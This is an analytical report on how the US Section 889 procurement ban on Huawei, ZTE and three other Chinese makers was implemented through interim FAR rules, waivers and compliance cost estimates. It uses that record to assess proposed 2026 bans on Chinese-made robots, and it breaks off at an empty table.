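# What the US Ban on Huawei and ZTE Equipment Predicts for Bans on AI Robots and Their Parts

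## What Section 889 bans and why it is compared with robot bans

Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 bars US federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment made by five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua), and from signing contracts with firms that use that equipment. The act is the yearly law that sets policy and spending levels for the armed forces, but Section 889 applies to every executive agency. President Trump signed it on 13 August 2018. Eight years later, US regulators and lawmakers are writing bans on robots made in China, and Section 889 has been in force long enough that there is now evidence of how it has worked.

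### Why Congress acted, and against whom

Huawei and ZTE make the switches, routers and radio gear that phone and internet companies use to build their networks. *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (Gallagher, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, lists them among the world's four major makers of such equipment, with Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden, and ranks Huawei as probably the largest. US officials had worried about Huawei for more than two decades, citing its ties to the Chinese government and military, the state financing behind its growth abroad, and the chance that someone could use its equipment for espionage or sabotage. 5G mobile networks, which connect industrial machines as well as phones, increased their concern. In December 2017 Congress barred Huawei equipment from certain Defense Department networks, and eight months later Section 889 extended the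 restriction to the whole executive branch.

The agencies that turned the law into contracting rules gave their reasons in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020). They wrote that Chinese companies must by law cooperate with China's intelligence services, so those services might be able to control equipment that a contractor relies on, in peacetime or in a crisis. Because the concern is who could compel the manufacturer, the argument holds even if no one has found a hidden flaw in a particular router or camera. It would apply equally to any other connected device from a company under the same legal duty.

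Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, a procurement website's copy of the statute and the negotiators' explanatory note, shows that the House bill named all five companies while the Senate's named only Huawei and ZTE. The negotiated text kept all five. It covers any telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but covers equipment from Hytera, which makes two-way radios, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua only when it is for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. The ban also applies to subsidiaries and affiliates of all five. The Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the FBI, can add other companies that he reasonably believes are owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected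 to the Chinese government.

### Part A, Part B and the contract clause

Part A, in force since 13 August 2019, forbids agencies to buy covered equipment or anything that depends on it. Part B, in force since 13 August 2020, forbids agencies to sign, extend or renew a contract with a firm that uses such equipment, even if that use is unrelated to federal work. For example, Part A would not stop a furniture maker with Huawei routers in its office network from selling desks to the government, since the desks contain no telecommunications equipment, but Part B would, because the firm uses the routers.

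Part B is broad, but the rule-writers concluded that it applies only to the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the agency, because the statute refers only to the entity with which the agency contracts. Part A also applies to subcontractors at every level. A separate subsection forbids agencies to spend loan and grant money on the same equipment. The Election Assistance Commission's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022) explains to the state and local bodies the commission funds that this ban has covered recipients of federal grants since 13 August 2020.

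Section 889 directs the heads of federal agencies, and a private company has no obligations under it until it bids for or signs a federal contract. Those obligations come through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which issue the FAR jointly, carried out Section 889 in four rules between August 2019 and August 2020, listed on the government's *Section 889 Policies* page. The rules added a subpart to the FAR and two standard texts that contracting officers must use. One goes into the invitation to bid and requires each bidder to state whether it will supply covered equipment and whether it uses any. The other is a contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), which bars the contractor from supplying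 covered equipment. If the contractor discovers some during the work, it has one business day to report the brand, model and supplier.

The bidder's statement is a self-certification based on a "reasonable inquiry", meaning a search of the information the firm already has about who made its equipment. The rule requires no internal or outside audit, so enforcement starts with what the firm knows about its own purchases. A false statement is a breach of contract, and the firm can lose both the contract and money as a result.

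US law exempts small purchases and ordinary commercial goods from many procurement requirements unless officials decide otherwise. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019), the Federal Register rule for Part A, applies the ban to both, because the agencies judged that a risky device is no safer when it is cheap or sold to the general public. The ban therefore covers even a single camera that an agency employee buys from a shop.

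### When a part makes the whole product covered

Few buyers would knowingly order a Huawei switch after August 2019, so the harder cases involve covered equipment inside something else. Section 889 applies to any product, system or service that uses covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component" of any system, or as "critical technology" in one. Under the contract clause, a component is substantial or essential if the product needs it to work properly. Critical technology means items on certain existing government control lists, including the munitions list and export controls on devices for secret listening. The agencies copied this definition from a 2018 law on foreign investment. It also includes dangerous pathogens, which have little to do with telecommunications, but the agencies accepted the mismatch because a category with no telecommunications equipment in it imposes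 no burden.

Section 889 applies to parts inside a product, but only to parts from certain makers. Suppose an agency orders an alarm system from an American supplier, and the system's cameras come from Dahua. The purchase is illegal whatever brand is on the control panel, because the system cannot work without cameras. The purchase would be legal under Section 889 if the cameras came from a Chinese manufacturer that Congress did not name, that has no corporate tie to the five named companies, and that the Secretary of Defense has not added. This is true even if the cameras are technically identical.

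Two exceptions narrow the ban further. It does not apply to equipment that can neither route user data nor make that data visible to anyone. It also does not apply to a service that connects to another company's facilities, such as when an agency's mobile phones roam onto a network that contains Huawei equipment. The rule-writers read this second exception as applying only to what the agency itself buys. A contractor therefore needs a waiver, which is official permission to depart from the ban for a particular time or purpose, if it uses covered equipment to obtain backhaul, the links that join local networks to a provider's core network.

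Buyers often lack the information they need to apply the test. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that manufacturers were reluctant to share details of their supply chains, and that nobody keeps a complete and authoritative list of the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026), the officials also said that any such list would go out of date as companies changed their names or bought and sold divisions.

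### Four things a ban can forbid

Section 889 lets agencies keep using equipment they bought before the ban. In December 2025 the Treasury still had some analogue cameras of this kind in one building, though it was acquiring replacements. Because the ban also covers services, an agency cannot renew a contract to repair or replace covered cameras, so they tend to disappear as they wear out. Part B covers contractors' use of the equipment, regardless of when they bought it, so a company may have to remove a camera model that its government customer can keep.

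The difference between buying and using is one of several that matter when comparing bans. A government can forbid its agencies to buy a product, as Part A does, or refuse to contract with firms that use it, as Part B does. It can also forbid its agencies to operate the product, which requires them to retire any they have, or forbid anyone to sell it in the country.

The United States does the last of these mainly through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications. Most electronic devices need an FCC equipment authorization before import or sale. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List, which names products that national security agencies have judged an unacceptable risk, cannot get a new authorization. Section 889 itself did not ban private sales. On the day Part B took effect, a shop could still sell a Hikvision camera to any customer who did not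 want federal work. The FCC added the same five companies to the Covered List in March 2021, and that November Congress told it to stop authorizing listed equipment. Any estimate of how much Section 889 reduced sales of Huawei or Hikvision products after 2021 has to separate its effect from that of the listing.

### The robot bans of 2026

On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", including humanoid robots and four-legged "robot dogs", to the Covered List. In March, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer had introduced the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop agencies from buying ground robots made by companies from China and other designated countries and, a year after enactment, from operating them. The House passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July. Section 163 would bar the Pentagon from buying,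 leasing or operating humanoids linked to foreign adversaries, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes a further requirement that the Pentagon begin deciding whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House text with a separate one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

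Set beside the telecommunications bans, these measures fall as follows.

| What the ban forbids | Telecommunications and cameras | Robots | Equipment already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies buying it | Section 889, Part A | Senate bill; House defence bill (Pentagon only) | May stay in use |
| Agencies contracting with its users | Section 889, Part B | No counterpart in the Senate bill | Contractor must remove it or obtain a waiver |
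| Agencies operating it | Not in Section 889 | Senate bill; House defence bill (Pentagon only) | Agencies must stop using it |
| Anyone selling it in the country | Covered List, from 2021 | Covered List, from July 2026 | May stay in use; models with an earlier authorization may stay on sale |

The only robot ban in force thus does not overlap with Section 889. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, the robot listing does not affect sales to federal agencies or their use of the machines. The bills in Congress are more similar to Part A.

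### What has to match

The record of one ban can predict another's only if the bans and their markets are alike in several ways. The first is what the ban forbids, because that determines who must change their behaviour and who checks. Part A depends on thousands of purchasing officers and on bidders' statements about themselves. An FCC listing applies at a single point, before a new model reaches any customer. If self-certification has worked badly, that is evidence against a purchase ban on robots that relies on it, but only weak evidence about an FCC listing.

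How a ban identifies its targets matters nearly as much. Section 889 names companies. The FCC listed robots by place of production, whatever the nationality of the producer, and the Senate bill goes by where the manufacturer is based or which government influences it. Sellers have an incentive to get around a ban on names by selling under another name, and a ban on places by moving final assembly, which shifts the dispute to what counts as production. The Senate bill also has no equivalent to Section 889's component test. It defines a banned robot by who manufactured or assembled it, so an American-assembled robot full of Chinese motors would pass.

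A ban's effect on the market depends mainly on what buyers can get instead. A telecommunications company that gave up Huawei could turn to Nokia or Ericsson. Buyers of humanoid robots have less choice because China has roughly 85 per cent of the world market, according to *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026). Manufacturers shipped about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 of them, while the US companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. A ban mostly redirects spending when good substitutes exist, but a shortage of them would probably lead more buyers to request waivers or go without.

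Robot bans may have an advantage over Section 889 because there is far less equipment to remove. Chinese equipment was already in American networks when Section 889 took effect, and the Rural Wireless Association estimated that the ban would affect at least a quarter of its member carriers. Congress later set aside $1.9 billion to remove Huawei and similar equipment. Humanoids are selling in the thousands worldwide, so the evidence about removal costs may apply poorly to robot bans, even if the evidence about evasion applies well.

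Each kind of evidence covers only part of this comparison. The rulemaking and waiver record shows how quickly agencies turned a statutory deadline into working rules and where they needed more time, but not whether the equipment was removed. The official cost estimates are forecasts, and the agencies admitted that they had no reliable data on what it would cost a firm to search its systems. Audits come closer to measuring results, but GAO's covered only six departments, and network scans can miss classified systems and equipment that is not connected to a network. Purchase records and court cases include only violations that someone noticed, so they give a minimum for evasion but no maximum. The later bans on drones and routers resemble the robot listing most closely because the FCC also defined them by place of production, but they are very recent. Drones joined the Covered List on 22 December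 2025 and routers on 23 March 2026.

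## Deadlines, interim rules and waivers

Congress wrote Section 889's starting dates into the law, one year after signature for Part A and two years for Part B. Both bans began on those dates, but agencies were still writing the contract rules to carry them out, and some buyers and suppliers received permission to comply later. The agencies published all four rules as interim rules, which take effect before the agencies have considered public comments. As of June 2026, they had not replaced any of the four with a final rule.

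### Four interim rules

The rules come from the FAR Council, which consists of the three agencies that issue the FAR and the White House's procurement policy office.

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | President Trump signs Section 889 into law | Part A to start after one year, Part B after two |
| 13 August 2019 | Interim rule for Part A | In force the same day |
| 13 December 2019 | Interim rule adding a yearly statement for Part A | In force the same day |
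| 14 July 2020 | Interim rule for Part B | In force 30 days later, on 13 August |
| 27 August 2020 | Interim rule adding a yearly statement for Part B | In force 60 days later, on 26 October |
| April 2024 | Council creates an empty FAR Part 40 for security rules | No change for contractors |
| 2025 | Council releases rewritten text, including Part 40 | Applies wherever an agency adopts it |
| 23 June 2026 | Council proposes a rule to replace the interim ones | None until the council issues a final rule |

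The council published half of the interim rules because a database was not ready. The August 2019 rule required each bidder to state, on every bid, whether it would supply covered equipment. The council wanted firms to answer once a year instead, in the System for Award Management (SAM), where contractors register, and to let those that answered "does not" skip the question on individual bids. But it had not updated SAM when the ban began. According to *Publication of FAC 2020-03*, the government's guidance on the December 2019 rule, that rule added the yearly question. SAM was again not ready when Part B began eight months later, and the August 2020 rule in the Federal Register added a yearly question for that part. For about ten weeks, firms had to state on every bid whether they used covered equipment.

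The Part B rule came late. US law normally requires 60 days' notice and a chance for the public to comment before a procurement rule takes effect. Contractors got 30 days' notice, and the comment period ended a month after the ban began. The council explained in the Federal Register that it had worked on Part A first because that deadline came first, that it had held public meetings on Part B between July 2019 and March 2020, and that the pandemic had then diverted staff across the government. The pandemic can only be part of the explanation. The council had 23 months between the signing of the law and the publication of the Part B rule, and by its own account it sped up work on Part B only after the December 2019 rule, when eight months remained.

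The ban would have started even if the council had published no rule. Contractors had told officials that they did not understand the scope of Part B. The council feared that without a rule some would refuse federal work, because a wrong statement could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises firms that deceive the government to get its money. It also expected that each agency would otherwise write its own version. An interim rule avoided both problems but put untested wording into force.

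If agencies carry out the Senate's robot bill through the FAR, the history of Part A suggests that they could issue an interim rule within the bill's one-year deadline but would not have time to consider public comments first.

### No final rule by mid-2026

In July 2020 the council wrote that it would consider the comments and then issue a final rule for Part B. Part B applies only to the firm that signs the contract, so a corporate group can keep Hikvision cameras in one subsidiary and bid through another. The council was considering extending the rule to the bidder's US parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, starting no later than 13 August 2021. That date passed without a final rule. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley dated 23 June 2026, lists Part A and Part B among seven earlier rulemakings that were still open.

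An interim rule binds contractors as fully as a final one, so the delay did not weaken the ban, but it left contractors without answers to basic questions. An October article on JD Supra (2020), a website that carries law firms' commentary, describes a July 2020 information session that the General Services Administration (GSA) held for contractors. GSA could not tell them whether Part B applied to equipment that employees used while working from home, how it applied to cloud services, or what a contractor abroad should do if it had no alternative to the banned equipment. The council received comments from 71 companies, associations and agencies, many of which raised the same points. It proposed an answer on employees' equipment in June 2026.

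Some commenters objected to the planned extension to affiliates. The council has not said publicly whether their objections caused the delay. Wiley's two summaries of the 2026 proposal do not mention the extension.

### Section 889 in the rewritten FAR

The government is rewriting the whole FAR and moving Section 889 to a new place in it. In April 2024 DoD, GSA, and NASA created Part 40 for rules on information security and supply chains, but left the existing rules where they were. On 15 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to cut the FAR back to provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound purchasing. The ban meets that standard because Congress enacted it.

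Wiley's tracker, *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* (2026), describes a two-stage process. The council first publishes model text, which each agency adopts through a "class deviation", a standing permission to depart from the official FAR. Formal rulemaking with public comment follows. Nearly all agencies have adopted the model text, so contracting officers have been working from wording that has not yet gone through formal rulemaking.

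The model text, *FAR Overhaul*, lists the telecommunications ban as one of eight prohibitions, alongside those on TikTok, the Russian software maker Kaspersky and certain foreign drones. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted a deviation that replaces the separate Section 889 bidder's statement with one that covers several bans. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) adds a section that combines Part A with the narrower ban on Huawei equipment in defence networks that Congress passed in 2017. A Pentagon supplier may therefore have to read two versions of Part A.

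The June 2026 proposal would make the new arrangement permanent and change the substance of the Section 889 rules. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) and *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (Wiley, 2026) describe the main changes.

| Point | Interim rules | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Search before a bidder states that it will not supply covered equipment | None required | Reasonable inquiry |
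| How a bidder makes its statement | Yearly in SAM, or on each bid | By submitting an offer, unless it discloses a problem |
| Time to report covered equipment found during the work | One business day | 72 hours |
| Equipment "produced" by a named company | No definition | Includes equipment the company designed or developed, and covers licensed intellectual property |
| "Critical technology" | Items on existing government control lists | Technology without which a system cannot adequately work |
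| A contractor's "use" of equipment | No definition | Excludes commercial sales, maintenance, testing, warranty work and employees' personal equipment |

The proposal would correct an inconsistency in the interim rules. A firm must search its records before stating that it does not use covered equipment in its own offices, but not before stating that it will not sell any to the government. The rules on sales to agencies have been looser for seven years, even though Congress banned those sales first.

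The definition of "produced" matters most for robots. A named company can design a component, or license the design, and leave the manufacturing to a firm that Congress did not name. The new wording is meant to cover such a component. The Senate's robot bill has no component test, so it would not cover it.

The council took comments until 23 July 2026. Comments on a companion notice, *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), were due by 24 August. That notice covers a plan to merge the paperwork approvals for Section 889 with those for other bans. Wiley reported that the final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026. If Congress bans federal purchases of Chinese robots, the FAR Council will probably add the ban to the same list, with the same clause, inquiry standard and reporting period. That would spare the council some of the drafting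 that slowed Part B, but it would still have to decide what counts as a robot and as a prohibited maker.

### Two routes to a waiver

Under Section 889, the head of an agency could grant a particular contractor a one-time waiver to give it more time. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, can grant a waiver after finding that it is in the country's national security interests.

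GAO's 2026 report gives 13 August 2021 as the last day for waivers by agency heads. That is correct for Part A, the purchase ban GAO was examining, but the July 2020 FAR text sets a limit of 13 August 2022 for Part B. Under either part, these waivers could last no more than two years from the start of the ban. The law sets no end date for waivers by the Director, which have been the only kind available since August 2022.

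Under Part B, agencies treated a bidder that disclosed using covered equipment as asking for a waiver, but each agency decided whether to pursue one. If it did, the bidder had to justify the extra time, list all the covered equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for removing it. The agency then had to consult the Director's office and confirm that it had no information suggesting a material increase in risk to national security. It had to notify that office and the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body on supply-chain threats, 15 days before granting the waiver, and inform Congress within 30 days afterwards. In an emergency, an agency could grant the waiver first and then notify all three.

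Under this procedure, choosing another bidder was easier than seeking a waiver. The FAR Council expected a waiver to take at least a few weeks, and wrote that an agency short of time could reasonably give the contract to a firm that did not need one. A waiver from one agency did not apply at another, so a firm that sold to several agencies might have had to make its case to each. The council declined to write a common procedure because agencies' missions and risks differ. The arrangement works when an agency has several compliant bidders, as with furniture or office cleaning, but it offers little to an agency that needs something only covered equipment can provide.

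Both routes excuse particular buyers or contractors, whereas the FCC's Conditional Approvals for drones and routers exempt the products themselves.

### The waivers on record

The best-documented waiver went to the Defense Department. In August 2020, after Part B had taken effect, a law firm's alert on JD Supra (2020) reported that the Director had granted the department a temporary waiver while considering a broader request. The firm thought this was a response to contractors who could not comply in time. It could not find the waiver on the department's website or the Director's.

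According to the October article, the temporary waiver covered certain low-risk purchases until 30 September 2020. On 29 September, the Director's office extended it to September 2022 for transportation and for companies that make "low-risk, high-volume items" such as food, clothing and construction materials. A company that sewed uniforms could keep selling to the Pentagon with Dahua cameras in its warehouse. PubKGroup's *Agencies, Contractors Get More Time to Purge Chinese-Made Telecom Gear*, a short item from a news service for contractors, gives the same end date, the close of fiscal year 2022, which was seven weeks after the latest end date an agency head could have allowed for a waiver.

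According to the same October article, the Director's office also gave the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid programmes, a waiver for internet and phone services. The waiver was due to end on 30 September 2020, but the office extended it to 30 September 2022. The article gives no reason for the waiver, but several commenters on the Part B rule pointed out that contractors could not comply in countries where Huawei or another named company had built the entire phone network, which may explain it. The evidence for this waiver is thinner than for the Pentagon's because it comes only from that article.

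In the third case, Justice Department officials told GAO that they hold waivers from the Director's office to buy covered cell phones for countries where no other phones work on the local networks. Under risk controls agreed with that office in a memorandum, agents may not connect the phones to the department's networks and are told to avoid discussing sensitive operations on them. GAO does not report when the waivers began, when they end or how many phones they cover.

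The Pentagon's waiver gave suppliers more time to comply when their cameras and routers had little to do with what they sold. Part B created that problem, and the Senate's robot bill has no equivalent, so it would not need such a waiver. The Justice Department's waivers exist because agents had no substitute. That is a more likely reason for waivers under a robot ban, because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. But few agencies depend on humanoids yet, whereas an agent posted abroad cannot easily work without a phone, so some agencies would probably wait for an American model instead of applying for a waiver.

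Much about the waivers is not public. The July 2020 rule requires notice of an agency head's waiver to go to congressional committees and two government bodies, but does not require the agency to publish it. For its paperwork estimate, the FAR Council assumed 20,000 waiver requests, each taking a contractor 160 hours, and acknowledged that it had no data to support the number of requests. Neither the interim rules nor GAO's report gives the number of waivers that agency heads granted. GAO also examined the State Department, whose staff work in many countries where Huawei supplies the networks, but its report describes no waiver there.

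### Whether the deadlines slipped

Both parts of the ban took effect on the dates Congress set, and the Director's waivers exempted certain purchases without moving either date for anyone else. Some accounts of the waivers have nonetheless encouraged the idea that the government missed its deadlines. When the Director extended the waivers, for example, PubKGroup reported that Chinese equipment would stay in the government's supply chain for years despite a law that already banned it.

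The FAR Council fell behind with the rules. The yearly statement for Part A arrived four months after that part's ban began, the one for Part B took effect more than two months after its ban, and neither part had a final rule by June 2026. These delays did not extend contractors' deadlines. If anything, they made the deadlines harder to meet, since firms had a month to read the Part B rule, search their records and decide whether to replace equipment.

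Some firms postponed compliance, and most of them needed no waiver to do so, because Part B applies to a firm only at its next contract decision. A company that signed a three-year contract in July 2020, with no renewals and no other federal business, could legally have kept its Huawei routers until 2023. The council shortened this delay for contracts under which agencies order goods as needed by telling contracting officers to add the new clause before placing further orders.

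Some agencies did not follow that instruction. According to the October article on JD Supra, the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, asked its contractors for signed statements of compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs had not asked for them and was still ordering from firms that had not provided them. In September 2020 the GSA office that oversees the approval of cloud services for government use acknowledged that it was still working out how to make its own contractors comply. The article is written for contractors and argues for a more consistent approach, so it may emphasize the inconsistencies, but it names the agencies involved. It covers only the first two months of Part B, and later practice may have been more uniform.

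The date a ban on buying robots takes effect would therefore be a poor guide to when purchasing changes. Agencies would probably have a rule on time but apply it at different speeds, at least in the first few months. A ban on operating robots would have less of this problem because it would apply to every machine an agency owns on the same day, regardless of its contracts.

None of these documents records whether a firm removed a router or an agency stopped buying cameras. Under the interim rules, a contracting officer may accept a bidder's statement that it does not use covered equipment unless there is reason to doubt it. A company with no Huawei routers can truthfully make that statement, and so can one that never recorded who made its routers. An agency without a waiver may have had only compliant bidders, or it may never have asked bidders about their equipment.

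## What compliance was expected to cost, and what contractors reported

When the FAR Council published the Part B rule in July 2020, it estimated that contractors would spend at least $12 billion on compliance in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. The better-known figure of $11 billion is the part of the first-year total that covers stating on every bid whether the firm uses covered equipment. The council did not separately estimate the cost of searching a company's systems or replacing any covered equipment found, because it lacked the data.

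### What a contractor had to do

The July 2020 rule in the Federal Register describes the steps the council expected a contractor to take. The contractor reads the rule, searches for covered equipment, trains its purchasing staff, replaces the equipment if it chooses to, and makes its statements to the government. A firm may keep its Huawei routers if it gives up new federal contracts.

The search, called a "reasonable inquiry", in practice means going through purchase documents and other records. It also covers equipment that a firm uses but a supplier owns. The council left open how far this goes, and asked the public how much control firms have over systems that someone else provides, such as a landlord.

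The firm then makes its statement, which since October 2020 it has normally done once a year in SAM. A firm that answers "does not" about both supplying and using covered equipment need not make another statement until the following year. A firm that answers "does" must answer again on each bid, name the equipment's producer, brand and model, and explain its proposed use.

A firm must also report covered equipment within one business day if a subcontractor or anyone else tells it about the equipment. Within ten business days of that report, the firm must describe what it had done to keep the equipment out and what it will do in future, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). Defence contractors send these reports to a Pentagon website, and other contractors send them to their contracting officer.

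Only Part A passes down to subcontractors, so a subcontractor may keep Hikvision cameras in its own warehouse as long as it does not supply such cameras for the government's use and the main contractor does not use them.

Part B covers equipment unrelated to federal work because Congress wrote it as a condition on the company. The statute bars contracts with "an entity that uses" the equipment and does not mention what the entity uses it for. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *Huawei Rule Part 2*, a client alert on the July 2020 rule, that the government had removed any need for a direct link between the equipment and a contract. The council's justification was that someone could steal sensitive data from a contractor's systems or disrupt its operations, and so disrupt the agencies that depend on it. An attacker could do either through a router in the head office or one on a federal project.

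Congress chose a narrower condition for drones. As Wiley explains in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain*, the drone ban stops contractors from operating prohibited drones while performing a federal contract. A contractor can apply that test by checking only the drones it uses on the contract.

### How the council reached $11 billion

The council estimated that the statements would cost $11.05 billion, based on 102,792 firms, 378 statements per firm, three hours per statement, and $94.76 an hour. It used the same hourly rate for the other items in its estimate.

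| Item | Assumption | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the new statement | 20 hours for each of 387,967 registered firms | $735 million | $150 million |
| Learning about the contract clause | 8 hours for each of 102,792 firms with contracts | $78 million | $15.6 million |
| Training staff | 4 hours for each registered firm | $147 million | $15 million |
| Statement on each bid | 3 hours, 378 times a year, for each firm with contracts | $11 billion | $2.2 billion |
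| Reports after a discovery | 3 hours, 5 times a year, for 5,140 firms | $7.3 million | $3.6 million |
| Searching the firm's systems | No estimate | – | – |
| Removing and replacing equipment | No estimate | – | – |

The numbers of firms came from government databases. The hourly rate is the pay of a fairly senior federal employee, $47.38, doubled to cover overheads and benefits. The council's experts used their judgement to estimate the hours and the share of contract winners expected to report a discovery, 5 per cent. That share is the only input that resembles a share of firms holding covered equipment, and it affects only the $7.3 million item. The $11 billion would be the same if no contractor owned any covered equipment, because every bidder has to answer the question.

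The weakest step is multiplying three hours by 378, because a company would do the search once and copy the answer onto later bids. The multiplication has each firm spending an average of 1,134 hours a year, worth about $107,000, answering the same question. Across all firms, that is 117 million hours, or the full-time work of about 56,000 people.

The number 378 is also doubtful. The council divided 38.9 million awards a year by the number of firms that won them, which leaves out losing bids and so lowers the total. It had assumed two bids per award in its estimate for Part A, and it assumed three when it estimated its own reviewing time six weeks after the Part B rule. But the award count itself may be far too high. The *Supporting Statement for Information Collection* for Part A, a paperwork justification from 2020, draws on the same contract database and implies about 3.9 million contracts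 and orders a year. Neither document explains the tenfold difference. With the lower number of awards, the $11 billion item would be about $1.1 billion.

The estimated cost falls to $2.2 billion in later years because for those years the council counted only newly registered firms that would win contracts, about 20,600 a year, at 378 statements each. The estimate leaves out existing contractors, even though the July rule would have required them to keep making a statement with every bid.

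The council estimated the government's own cost at another $11 billion in the first year, assuming that officials would also spend three hours on each statement. But contracting officers may normally accept a "does not" answer as it stands. The council acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" and thought better information would very likely raise its estimates.

### How the estimate shrank

The council's cost estimate fell when it let firms answer once a year. In its August 2020 rule in the Federal Register, it estimated that the yearly statement would take one hour, for a total of $36.8 million across all registered firms. That hour was meant to include the reasonable inquiry, for which the July rule had given no figure.

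It also assumed that only a fifth of firms would be able to skip the statement on each bid in the first year. That was very cautious, because a firm that answers "does" needs an exception or a waiver to win a contract, so most successful bidders would presumably answer "does not". Because of this assumption, the *Supporting Statement for Information Collection* for Part B, from late 2020, still put the cost of bid-by-bid statements at $8.8 billion.

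The table gives the official paperwork estimates since then, with each year's hours priced at the 2020 rate of $94.76 for comparison.

| Estimate | Bans included | Hours a year | Value at the 2020 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Part B | 119.8 million | $11.4 billion |
| December 2020 | Part B | 96.9 million | $9.2 billion |
| September 2023 | Parts A and B | 1.84 million | $174 million |
| May 2026 | Parts A and B | 1.84 million | $175 million |
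| June 2026, under the proposed FAR rewrite | Parts A and B, several other bans and some information-security duties | 0.21 million | $20 million |

The estimate fell by 98 per cent between December 2020 and September 2023, even though the 2023 figure includes Part A and contractors' duties had not changed. The notice in the Federal Register (2023) does not explain the fall, but it was probably because the council had stopped assuming that most firms would answer on every bid. It expected 31.5 million responses a year in 2020 but only about 905,000 in 2023, roughly one per firm.

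The June 2026 figure is lower still because only firms with something to disclose would file, an estimated 19,894 according to the Federal Register notice. But the same proposal would extend the reasonable inquiry to Part A, so many firms would have to search more even as the official paperwork burden fell by nearly nine-tenths. These estimates are a poor guide to the cost of compliance because they depend mostly on how often a firm has to file.

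All of these figures are forecasts of the burden of Section 889, and none of the notices includes what any contractor spent. The Federal Register's *Submission for OMB Review; Prohibition on Contracting with Entities Using Certain Telecommunications* (2020) lists four comments on the August 2020 paperwork notice. None of them addressed the estimated hours, and the council left the estimate unchanged. The council received no comments in 2023.

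### What industry expected

Trade groups and law firms wrote mostly about how far the ban would reach and gave few figures. Before the July 2020 rule, the National Defense Industrial Association warned its members in *What is Section 889?* that a contractor might lose federal work because its internet provider used Huawei or ZTE equipment. Its more extreme example was a contractor whose offices outside the United States had security cameras containing parts from those companies. The association also wrongly assumed that the ban would reach subcontractors that used the equipment.

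The rule confirmed some of these fears. Its exception for backhaul does not help contractors, and it has no general exemption for offices abroad.

ArentFox Schiff noted that the rule did not define "use" or "system". It suggested that commenters ask for a grace period because compliance could be costly and contractors might have few alternatives to the banned equipment. WilmerHale, another law firm, wrote in July 2020 that extending the ban to a bidder's US parents and affiliates would significantly increase the work of finding and replacing banned equipment. Neither firm estimated the cost. Both advise contractors and were writing before the rule took effect, so their alerts are better evidence of what was unclear than of what contractors later spent.

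The only industry figure the council cited was the Rural Wireless Association's estimate for its member carriers, which belong to the industry most likely to own Huawei equipment. The estimate doesn't show how many furniture makers or software companies had any.

Small firms were the most exposed to fixed costs. About three-quarters of registered firms are small, and the council estimated the same 24 hours of reading and training, at a cost of about $2,300, for a ten-person company as for a large defence manufacturer. The council recognised that some small firms lacked the resources to update their supply-chain records efficiently. It also expected demand to raise compliance consultants' fees, which small firms would find harder to pay.

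The council also expected that contractors would pass on some of their costs, that some commercial firms would leave the federal market, and that agencies might find no supplier for some needs. It thought the risk was greatest in fields of rapid innovation such as digital services, where the government is a small customer. Robotics fits that description. In July 2020 the council asked firms what removal would cost them and whether the rule would make them less willing to sell to the government. Its paperwork notices of 2023 and 2026 include no figures from the answers.

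The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' group, raised questions about enforcement in *Multiple Award Schedule Key Areas Impacting Compliance*, a paper dated 12 June 2026 about the catalogue contracts that GSA runs for other agencies. It asked how GSA judges compliance with Section 889, where GSA's automated tools get their data, and how a contractor can respond to a finding. A firm that has done its own inquiry may now have to defend the result against a finding based on data it cannot see. The official estimates include no separate item for that work.

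### A robot ban at the same unit costs

The council's unit costs can be used to compare two hypothetical bans on Chinese robots. One bars agencies from buying the robots, as Part A does for telecommunications equipment. The other also bars agencies from contracting with firms that use them, as Part B does.

This comparison uses the same 387,967 firms registered in 2020 and the same rate of $94.76 an hour for both bans. For Part A, the council estimated that a firm would need five minutes to state that it was not supplying covered equipment. For Part B, it estimated one hour for a yearly statement about use and three hours for a statement with each bid.

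| How often firms answer | Purchase ban only | Purchase ban plus ban on contractors' use |
|---|---|---|
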